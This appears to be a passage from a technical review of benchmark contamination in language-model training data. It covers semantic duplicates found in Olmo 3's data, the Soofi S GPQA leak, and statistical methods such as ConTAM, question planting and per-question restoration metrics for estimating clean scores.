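Spiesberger and colleagues addressed both questions in a February 2026 paper, which they have since revised. They chose Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish its training data. They searched a 1% random sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

First they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure is

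cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. High similarity alone doesn't make two problems the same. Below about 0.35, hardly any pairs were duplicates, but even above 0.8 the share was only 60% to 85%.

The researchers therefore used language models to look for duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces, whose competition problems are harder. For each problem, they took 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five training datasets. One of Google's Gemini models decided which candidates were duplicates, and a larger Gemini model checked those it had accepted.

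Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to test the first judge. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same problem. It missed 30.4% of CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. They conclude that their counts are lower limits.

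That doesn't follow for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because every additional candidate is another chance for a false match. If the two judges together wrongly accepted just 1% of non-duplicates, a problem with 500 unrelated candidates would have a 99% chance of at least one false match. This hardly matters for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates, far more than the judges' errors could explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The first judge accepted none of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but there were only 23 of them.

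### What counts as the same problem

One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into a single plain list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and works through it. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have different comments, variable names and structure, so an overlap search has little to match.

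Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. They call training on such items soft contamination. This definition covers much more than rewording. When they sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, paraphrases in the same language made up 10% of the CodeForces pairs and 19% of the MBPP pairs. The largest group was different problems that the same algorithm solves, which made up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs.

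In one accepted pair, the MBPP task is to find the greatest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string. The training item is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list, a standard programming exercise. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP task into that exercise, but the model has to supply this step itself. Another MBPP task is to calculate the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function containing the formula. Keeping MBPP secret would not have kept either item out of the training data, so under Angulo and colleagues' rule neither is contamination.

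### How common the duplicates were

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The most similar text was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP problems but only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. MBPP's duplicates are probably due more to how common its tasks are than to leaks from the benchmark, since any large collection of code will contain a function that computes the volume of a sphere.

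Standard filters removed very few of these duplicates. The table shows the percentage of confirmed pairs that each method would have caught.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| All tested methods together | 10.9 | 0.6 |

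The percentages are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which probably removed some of the easier matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a looser string search that tolerates replaced, added and missing words, and lists 36 contaminated benchmark items that only this search flagged. This search would probably still miss the flattening function, which solves the task with a different program.

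Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact copies of test questions, which can be detected without searching by meaning. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Olmo 3's developers had reported the model's score on the benchmark and have since fixed the error.

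That score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. If the copies caused all of it, the inflation formula implies that the model stored and used the answers to only about 13% of the copied puzzles. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies, so better general reasoning could also explain the later rise.

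### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on copies or semantic duplicates of the questions in one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on the original questions from both halves.

MuSR's murder mysteries suited this experiment well. Each is a long story about two suspects, written by a language model around a hidden tree of clues. The researchers made duplicates by having GPT-4 write new stories around the same tree, or around a tree with different clues about the innocent suspect. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes only the MuSR duplicates with the most changes.

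| Training material | Before training | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on the original stories or on new ones. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the seen questions, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves. But each MBPP figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between gains of 2 and 7 points on unseen questions may be due to chance. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because the model had trained on about half the test set before the experiment.

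The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the most similar training texts that were not duplicates. MuSR and MBPP scores hardly changed, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%. They conclude that topical similarity does not explain the gains. The comparison is weak for MuSR, because no text in the searched data had a similarity much above 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR mystery. The texts most similar to ZebraLogic puzzles were mostly far easier puzzles. MBPP gives the fairest comparison, since the training data contains many short programming tasks.

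### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

A model that trains on little besides duplicates may gain more than one that meets them among other data. To choose a realistic amount, Spiesberger and colleagues started from MBPP, where about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates:

0.1% × 40% = 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000

They then fine-tuned three base models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 semantic duplicates, with four different duplicates for each of 125 MuSR questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary examples alone, and on a mixture with four exact copies of each question in place of the semantic duplicates. The table shows accuracy in percent after ten passes through the data. Each question has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%.

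| Model and half | Ordinary examples only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen questions by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The result is clearer for the Qwen models than for Olmo 3, which showed no gain after five passes. More than half of Olmo 3's gap after ten passes came from a fall in the comparison model's score.

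Four in 10,000 is a realistic rate for easy programming tasks, but the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Over ten passes, the model also trained on duplicates of each seen question 40 times. The experiment therefore shows that duplicates can matter even when they are a small share of the training data, but it does not measure the inflation of any published MuSR score.

After training on exact copies, Olmo 3 got three quarters of the seen mysteries right but scored at chance on unseen ones. This may be because it trained on only 125 different mysteries, while the model given semantic duplicates trained on 500. Learning to weigh the clues helps more with new versions of a story than with repeated copies, which are easier to memorise. The two Qwen models also improved on unseen questions after training on exact copies, so they evidently memorised some stories and learned something about weighing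 the clues.

### Why unseen questions stop being a clean comparison

If test questions have leaked, an auditor may compare a model's score on the leaked questions with its score on the rest. Assuming that both groups are equally hard,

score on seen − score on unseen = (score on seen − clean score) − (score on unseen − clean score)

The gap equals the inflation on the seen questions only if the last bracket is zero. Any gain that reaches the unseen questions cancels out.

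Qwen3.5 9B shows how large the error can be. After training with semantic duplicates, it scored 77.6% on the seen half and 74.7% on the unseen half, or about 76% on all 250 questions. An auditor who took 74.7% as the clean score would put the inflation at about 1.5 points. The comparison model averaged 62.8%, so the real inflation was about 13 points. With exact copies, the gap between the halves was 25 points, so the auditor would at least have noticed a problem.

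Tests for memorised text would probably miss it too. Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on altered test questions will not complete the originals, so a model that learned from new stories is unlikely to recite the old ones.

In Hubble and in Bordt and colleagues' experiments, held-out questions remained a good comparison because training on the planted questions hardly changed the scores on the held-out ones. The planted questions mostly came without worked solutions and were mixed into a large body of other text. The benchmarks were also more varied than MuSR, where every mystery involves weighing means, motive and opportunity for two suspects. In PopQA, for example, knowing who wrote *Holiday* does not help with another question.

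### Leaked questions or ordinary practice

The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, so the gain on them can't come from memorised answers. Training on similar puzzles made the model better at solving this type of puzzle, which is an intended result of training.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for practices that bring training closer to the tasks in an evaluation, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing training text by its effect on benchmark scores. They do not regard this as misconduct and compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, a practice the organisers did not prohibit.

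Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. Fine-tuning every model on the same practice data shrank the newer models' lead to about half a point on both benchmarks.

A second experiment makes it less likely that memorised test questions produced the original lead. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When they presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorising the questions doesn't explain this difference well, since only the format changed, so newer models had apparently learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

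Much of the MuSR gain may have a similar source. The worked solutions came from Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on these mysteries, so Olmo 3 was also learning from a better solver. When Olmo 3 was trained on exact copies with solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, it reached 82.5% instead of 87.1%. Training on new mysteries from the same generator, with solutions from the same model, would show how much duplication adds. If the gain were just as large, a developer could get it without contamination.

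Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains "shallow" because they mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is weak. For MuSR, they used TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing gives about 24%, so TrueDetective may be too hard to show an improvement in MuSR-style reasoning. For ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, whose science questions have little to do with logic puzzles.

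The gain did carry over to HumanEval, the only related benchmark that had a similar task and on which the model scored well above chance. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised Olmo 3's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies of MBPP did not help. The semantic duplicates included several tested solutions to each task, with comments explaining the code, so the model may have become better at writing short Python functions. Calling that gain inflation would be misleading if the benchmark is meant to measure this skill.

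Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the broader objection that models may not need to generalise far if developers can train them on every common task. They reply that developers should then say so, and that training on many known tasks may not prepare a model for new ones.

Whether the MuSR gain is a problem depends on how people use the score. A model trained on murder mysteries will probably do better on new MuSR mysteries, so its score is a fair estimate of that ability. But MuSR is meant to measure reasoning over long texts in general, and the score overstates that ability if the training helps only with this kind of story. Giving every model the same task-specific training before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose, would make comparisons fairer but would not remove an advantage from memorised answers.

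### Soofi S and the reworded GPQA questions

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Its training data included QA-base, a collection of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. The consortium had added QA-base to teach the model test formats, which is a form of training on the test task. After the release, outsiders examining the published data found that QA-base also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, including some from its subset GPQA Diamond.

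According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium's program selected training data by the name "train", which let in GPQA's test set. GPQA has no practice questions, and the data platform Hugging Face lists its whole test set under that default name. The same mistake let in three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium used to evaluate the model.

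Olmo 3 was certainly trained on the leaked questions, but they may have caused much of the rise in its GPQA Diamond score or very little of it. The score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the stage of training that included QA-base. The developers were tracking benchmark scores and saw nothing unusual, because HumanEval rose by 18.3 points over the same period and MMLU's science and mathematics questions by 9.0.

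A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, is inconclusive. The consortium originally reported that Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Soofi S led by only 1.1 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, which makes the GPQA lead look suspicious. But it led by 15 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, so the GPQA gap is not the only large one. The two models' training data also differed in many ways besides the leak.

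The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models it had compared. According to The Decoder, project members see the discovery as evidence that openness works, because outsiders could find the questions only because the data was published. The consortium now checks which part of each benchmark it is using and screens its training data for n-gram overlap with the tests. The first check would have prevented this leak, but the overlap search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions, because they were reworded and some were in German.

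## Estimating the clean score: from dropping matched questions to planting known ones

The Soofi S consortium removed GPQA from its results because it knew that questions had leaked but not what the model would have scored without the leak. A developer who wants to keep a contaminated benchmark has to estimate that clean score. The traditional way is to search the training data for the test questions, drop the matching ones from the test and score the model on the rest.

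### Dropping the matched questions

OpenAI estimated clean scores for GPT-3 because a bug in its filter had left some test questions in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) flagged every test question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data, then compared the score on the unflagged questions with the score on the whole benchmark. It flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

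Many of the matches were harmless. On three reading benchmarks, the search flagged over 90% of the questions, but in every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and its answer.

The PIQA result was less clear. The search flagged 29% of the questions, and the score was 3 points lower without them. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers suspected that the matched questions were easier because PIQA's writers had copied them from web pages. They could not prove this, so they marked the score with an asterisk.

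The difficulty is easier to see in a formula. If f is the share of questions that match,

score on all questions − score on unmatched questions = f × (score on matched − score on unmatched)

The inflation from the matched questions is

f × (score on matched − clean score on matched)

The two are equal only if the model would have done equally well on both groups without exposure. On PIQA, 29% of the questions were matched, and dropping them lowered GPT-3's score by 3 points, so it scored about 10 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. Exposure could explain anywhere from none to all of that gap.

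Differences in difficulty can also hide inflation. For *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each exam question and searched for them in the training data. On the multiple-choice part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, 39 of 100 questions matched. GPT-4 got 64% of these right and 84% of the others, so dropping the matched questions raised its score from 76% to 84%. Seeing questions in training is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at answering them. The matched questions may have been harder, or the gap may be due to chance, since OpenAI made this comparison for more than 30 exam sections.

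Dropping matched questions lowered GPT-4's exam scores about as often as it raised them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect across the exams as a whole, but it provides little evidence about any single exam.

Meta found larger effects. *Llama 2* (2023) reported a significant benefit from contamination only on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) searched for matching runs of 8 tokens and chose for each benchmark how much of a question had to match. The table shows some of its estimated gains in percentage points. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Natural Questions asks for facts.

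| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Gain, 8 billion parameters | Gain, 70 billion | Gain, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |

The gains on PIQA and HellaSwag are nearly the same for the smallest and largest models. This would happen if the matched questions were easier for every model, as OpenAI suspected in 2020. It would also happen if the larger models memorised more but had fewer wrong answers left to correct.

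The BIG-Bench Hard figures are implausible as a measure of inflation. The largest model scored 85.9% on the whole benchmark, so a gain of 41 points means it scored about 45% on the 5% of questions that did not match. If those questions came mainly from a few of the hardest tasks, the gap could arise without any memorisation. For MMLU and HumanEval, the search flagged so many questions that Meta could not produce a usable estimate.

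### Choosing an overlap measure by its apparent benefit

Meta's procedure largely followed Singh and colleagues, who proposed the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) in 2024. They argue that a good overlap measure should flag the questions on which a model has an undue advantage. Each measure rates every question from 0 to 1, and the analyst needs a threshold above which a question counts as contaminated. ConTAM calculates the estimated performance gain at each threshold, meaning the score on all questions minus the score on the unflagged ones, and divides it by its uncertainty:

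z = estimated gain / (σ / √N)

Here N is the number of unflagged questions and σ is the standard deviation of the question scores across the whole benchmark, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

Suppose a model gets 70% of 1,000 questions right, which makes σ about 0.46. One threshold flags 400 questions, and the model scores 64% on the other 600. The gain is 6 points with a standard error of 1.9, so z is 3.2. A lower threshold flags 800 questions, and the model also scores 64% on the remaining 200. The gain is again 6 points, but z is only 1.9, so ConTAM selects the threshold that flags fewer questions.

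Singh and colleagues compared four overlap measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Three of the measures add up all the matches in a question, and the fourth counts only the longest. Adding up matches can overstate contamination in word problems, because they contain stock phrases such as "to make every square inch of the". Several such phrases from unrelated web pages can cover much of a question that appears on none of them.

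The longest-match measure showed a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other measures. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, only the longest-match measure showed any gain. Two auditors using different measures on the same model and training data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about those benchmarks.

The estimated gain also depended on the length of the runs. On PIQA, with one of the older measures, searching for runs of 10 tokens or more suggested a gain of at most about 4 points for the largest Llama 1 model. Searching for runs of 8 flagged more questions and gave a larger gain. With the best measure for each benchmark, the model's estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because their searches missed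 too much of it.

That conclusion depends on the flagged questions being no easier than the rest. Choosing measures by the largest gain will also favour those that happen to flag easy questions. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their evidence as correlational. They recommend the method only for measures that are already likely to capture contamination.

One of their examples shows how uncertain a match can be. The task in one GSM8K problem is to find how many wheels are left over after Henry assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data was the fragment "cars and 73 motorcycles." The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think the match is probably genuine, but the fragment contains neither the question nor the answer, and larger models solve more word problems anyway.

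ConTAM also counts a match as a false alarm if it comes with no gain in score, so it cannot detect leaks that don't raise the score. Such a leak seems to have happened with CharXiv and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Planting questions on purpose

To correct a score, an auditor needs to know which questions the model saw and how it would have answered them if it hadn't seen them. In May 2026, Wei and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Hubble, proposed a way for developers to estimate both, which they call spiking. Developers would plant a random selection of test questions in the training data, with a known number of copies of each, and keep others out.

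The planted questions show what a detector's output means. A membership inference method gives each question a number, but that number is not a probability of exposure. Platt scaling, a standard statistical method, turns it into one:

probability of exposure = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × detector output + b))

The developer chooses the values of a and b that best fit the formula to the planted and held-out questions, and can then apply it to questions that the model may or may not have seen. Wei and colleagues call the result a memorisation predictor, although it predicts exposure, since a question that the model saw and forgot still counts as seen.

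A second predictor estimates the chance that the tested model would have answered a question correctly without exposure. Wei and colleagues judged how easy each question was mostly by another language model's confidence in the right answer. They fitted the predictor to the tested model's results on clean questions.

### Four estimates from the same answers

For each of n questions, let y be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let s be the predicted probability that the model saw the question, and c the predicted chance that it would have been right without exposure. Wei and colleagues compare four estimates of the clean score, where Σ means adding up over all questions:

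naive = Σ y / n

reweighted = Σ (1 − s) y / Σ (1 − s)

imputed = Σ c / n

combined = Σ [s × c + (1 − s) × y] / n

The naive estimate is the ordinary score. The reweighted estimate gives less weight to questions the model probably saw, and drops a question if s is 1. The imputed estimate ignores the model's answers and uses predictions of which questions it would have got right. The combined estimate uses the actual result for questions that are probably clean and the prediction for those that probably aren't.

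For example, a model might take a test of ten questions. Six are clean, and it gets three of them right. The other four are hard questions that it saw in training, and it gets them all right. Without that exposure, it would have had a 25% chance of getting each one right.

- The naive score is 7/10, or 70%.
- Dropping the seen questions leaves 3 right out of 6, or 50%.
- The combined estimate is (3 + 4 × 0.25)/10, or 40%.

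The expected clean score is 40%. Dropping the seen questions removes the recalled answers, but it also removes the hardest part of the test, so the expected score on the remaining six questions is 50%, which is too high. If the four seen questions had been as hard as the others, the expected clean score would also have been 50%, and dropping them would have given the right estimate.

Real predictors are less certain. Suppose the detector gives the seen questions an 80% chance of exposure and the clean ones 20%, and the second predictor gives each clean question a 50% chance of a right answer. The reweighted estimate becomes 57% and the combined one 46%, so both remain somewhat inflated. The imputed estimate is still 40%, but only because the predictions for the clean questions are right on average. If the second predictor gave each of them 60% instead, the imputed estimate would be 46%, even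 though the actual results on those questions needed no correction.

### Testing the estimates on Hubble

Wei and colleagues could check the estimates because the standard model in each Hubble pair gives the clean score. They calibrated the predictors on half of the planted and held-out questions, about 4,000 per benchmark, and drew the test sets from the other half, with 30% of the questions planted. The table shows the typical error on MMLU in percentage points. In the last three columns, the planted questions had at least 64 copies and were all easy, all of medium difficulty or all hard.

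| Estimate | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy seen | Medium seen | Hard seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Reweighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputed | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |
| ConTAM's rule | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |

When the planted questions were a random mixture with many copies, the combined estimate removed most of the error. When they were all hard, reweighting helped little, for the same reason as in the ten-question example. The combined estimate halved the error in that case but was still 15 points off. Its predictions were nearly right on average across MMLU, but evidently too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

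When the leaked questions were easy, the uncorrected score was almost exactly right, and every correction made the estimate much worse. A developer would therefore need some idea of which questions had leaked before choosing an estimate.

None of the corrections improved the estimate much for questions planted once, which the detectors barely recognised. Wei and colleagues point out that there was also little to correct, since the naive error was under 2 points.

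The last row tests ConTAM's rule for choosing a threshold, but with detector outputs in place of text overlap. The rule typically flagged about 60% of the questions when only 30% had leaked. With one copy of each planted question, its error was 9.5 points on PIQA and 10.0 on HellaSwag, although the uncorrected scores were off by only 0.9. These errors are probably mostly overestimates of inflation, since the rule picks the threshold with the clearest apparent gain. The rule can evidently produce an apparent gain of 10 points where there is almost none. That is a good reason to doubt Meta's gains of 8 and 14 points for Llama 3 on the same two benchmarks, although this isn't a direct test of those figures, which came from text overlap.

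No estimate was best on every benchmark. For heavily copied PopQA questions, the combined estimate reduced the error from 24.0 points to 9.1, while the imputed estimate reduced it to 1.4.

### How many planted questions are enough

When questions were heavily copied, the reweighted estimate needed only about ten calibration examples. Platt scaling has just two numbers to fit, and Wei and colleagues spread the examples across the copy counts. The predictor of clean answers needed several hundred examples.

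Ten clean questions would be too few for a new test. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 625 questions. Planting is therefore most useful when clean questions are scarce. A developer with many hundreds of unseen questions could test the model on those instead, as long as they were comparable to the rest of the benchmark.

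Developers may not need to plant questions from every benchmark. When Wei and colleagues calibrated a detector on planted Wikipedia passages, the reweighted error for heavily copied questions fell from 13.1 to 5.5 points on MMLU and from 24.0 to 5.8 on PopQA. But when each question had been copied only once, the same calibration raised the error from 2.4 to 5.5 points on PopQA and from 0.9 to 5.7 on HellaSwag.

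Calibration also depends on how common leaks are. Suppose a detector output is four times as common among questions the model has seen as among clean ones. That output means an 80% chance of exposure in a calibration set where half the questions are planted, but only about 8% in a benchmark where 2% of the questions leaked. A developer who applied the 80% figure to that benchmark would discard or replace many clean results.

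### What planting requires and leaves out

Only someone with access to the training process can plant questions, so outsiders would depend on the developer's cooperation. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers could release the planted data so that auditors can analyse it themselves. They note that the developers of the open model Apertus have already inserted passages into its training data to study memorisation. The developer also needs some questions that the model has certainly not seen, which is hard to guarantee for an old benchmark.

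The planted questions must also resemble the accidental leaks. Hubble's copies were exact, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation does not cover paraphrases or near-copies. A detector calibrated on exact copies would probably give a reworded question too low a probability of exposure, so the model's inflated result on that question would stay in the score. Timing could cause a similar error. If the planted copies were spread through training but the real leak came near the end, the same detector output might indicate different probabilities of exposure for the two groups.

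The method deliberately does not correct for gains that spill over to unseen questions, because Wei and colleagues regard these gains as part of generalisation. Their simulation had no such gains because it used the standard model's answers for all clean questions. In the MuSR mysteries, training on new versions of some questions raised scores on the others by 10 points or more. The reweighted estimate would keep that gain, and the combined estimate would keep it on questions classified as clean.

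### The right average from the wrong answers

Some researchers try to stop a contaminated model from reciting instead of correcting its score afterwards. They intervene as the model picks each token, and usually judge success by whether its average score returns to that of a clean model. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this test can mislead.

In the ten-question example, suppose such a method leaves all four recalled answers intact but makes the model fail the three clean questions it had got right. The score is now 4/10, which matches the clean score of 40%, but the method has removed none of the inflation and has made three legitimate answers wrong.

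Hou and colleagues therefore compare the two models question by question. For each question, they subtract the clean model's chance of solving it from the treated model's chance. The positive differences are inflation that the method left in place, and the negative ones are ability that it destroyed. Averaged over all questions,

gap between average scores = |inflation left − ability destroyed|

error per question = inflation left + ability destroyed

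In the example, both parts are 30 points, so the gap is zero and the error per question is 60 points.

To test existing methods, Hou and colleagues made a clean model by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on general instructions and 660 GSM8K training questions. They then trained a copy further on data that included 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. For every test question, they sampled 50 answers to estimate each model's chance of solving it. The table gives the results in percentage points.

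| Method | Inflation left | Ability destroyed | Gap between averages | Error per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 2.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| LNE-blocking | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 18.8 |
| RailCap | 12.1 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 16.3 |
| Always answer wrongly | 0 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

LNE-blocking, which several of the same researchers had published a year earlier, suppresses the model's most likely answer to a question more strongly the more certain the model seems of it. Its average score is almost equal to the clean score, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. Their new method, RailCap, acts when the last four tokens match part of the model's own temperature-0 answer. It then lowers the probability of that answer's next token to that of the second most likely token. RailCap's average is further from the clean score, but it distorts the results on individual questions less.

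Part of the error per question is sampling noise. When Hou and colleagues sampled the clean model twice, the two sets of estimates differed by an average of 4.1 points per question, so even perfect restoration would have shown some error. Some of the remaining error may come from the extra training, which can change answers to questions that did not leak.

Another problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that a model that always answers wrongly has a smaller error per question than the untreated one, because there are many questions that the clean model rarely solves. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by the clean model's chance of solving them and give each group equal weight. Always answering wrongly then has the largest error, at 49.0 points, compared with 32.6 for no treatment, 29.3 for LNE-blocking and 19.1 for RailCap. The drawback is that a group with very few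 questions counts as much as one with hundreds.

An accurate average, which is all the planting method is meant to produce, may be enough for ranking models on one benchmark. But errors that cancel out on one set of questions may not cancel out on another. When Hou and colleagues contaminated models with reworded questions instead of exact copies, LNE-blocking had a larger grouped error than no treatment in all three models they tried.
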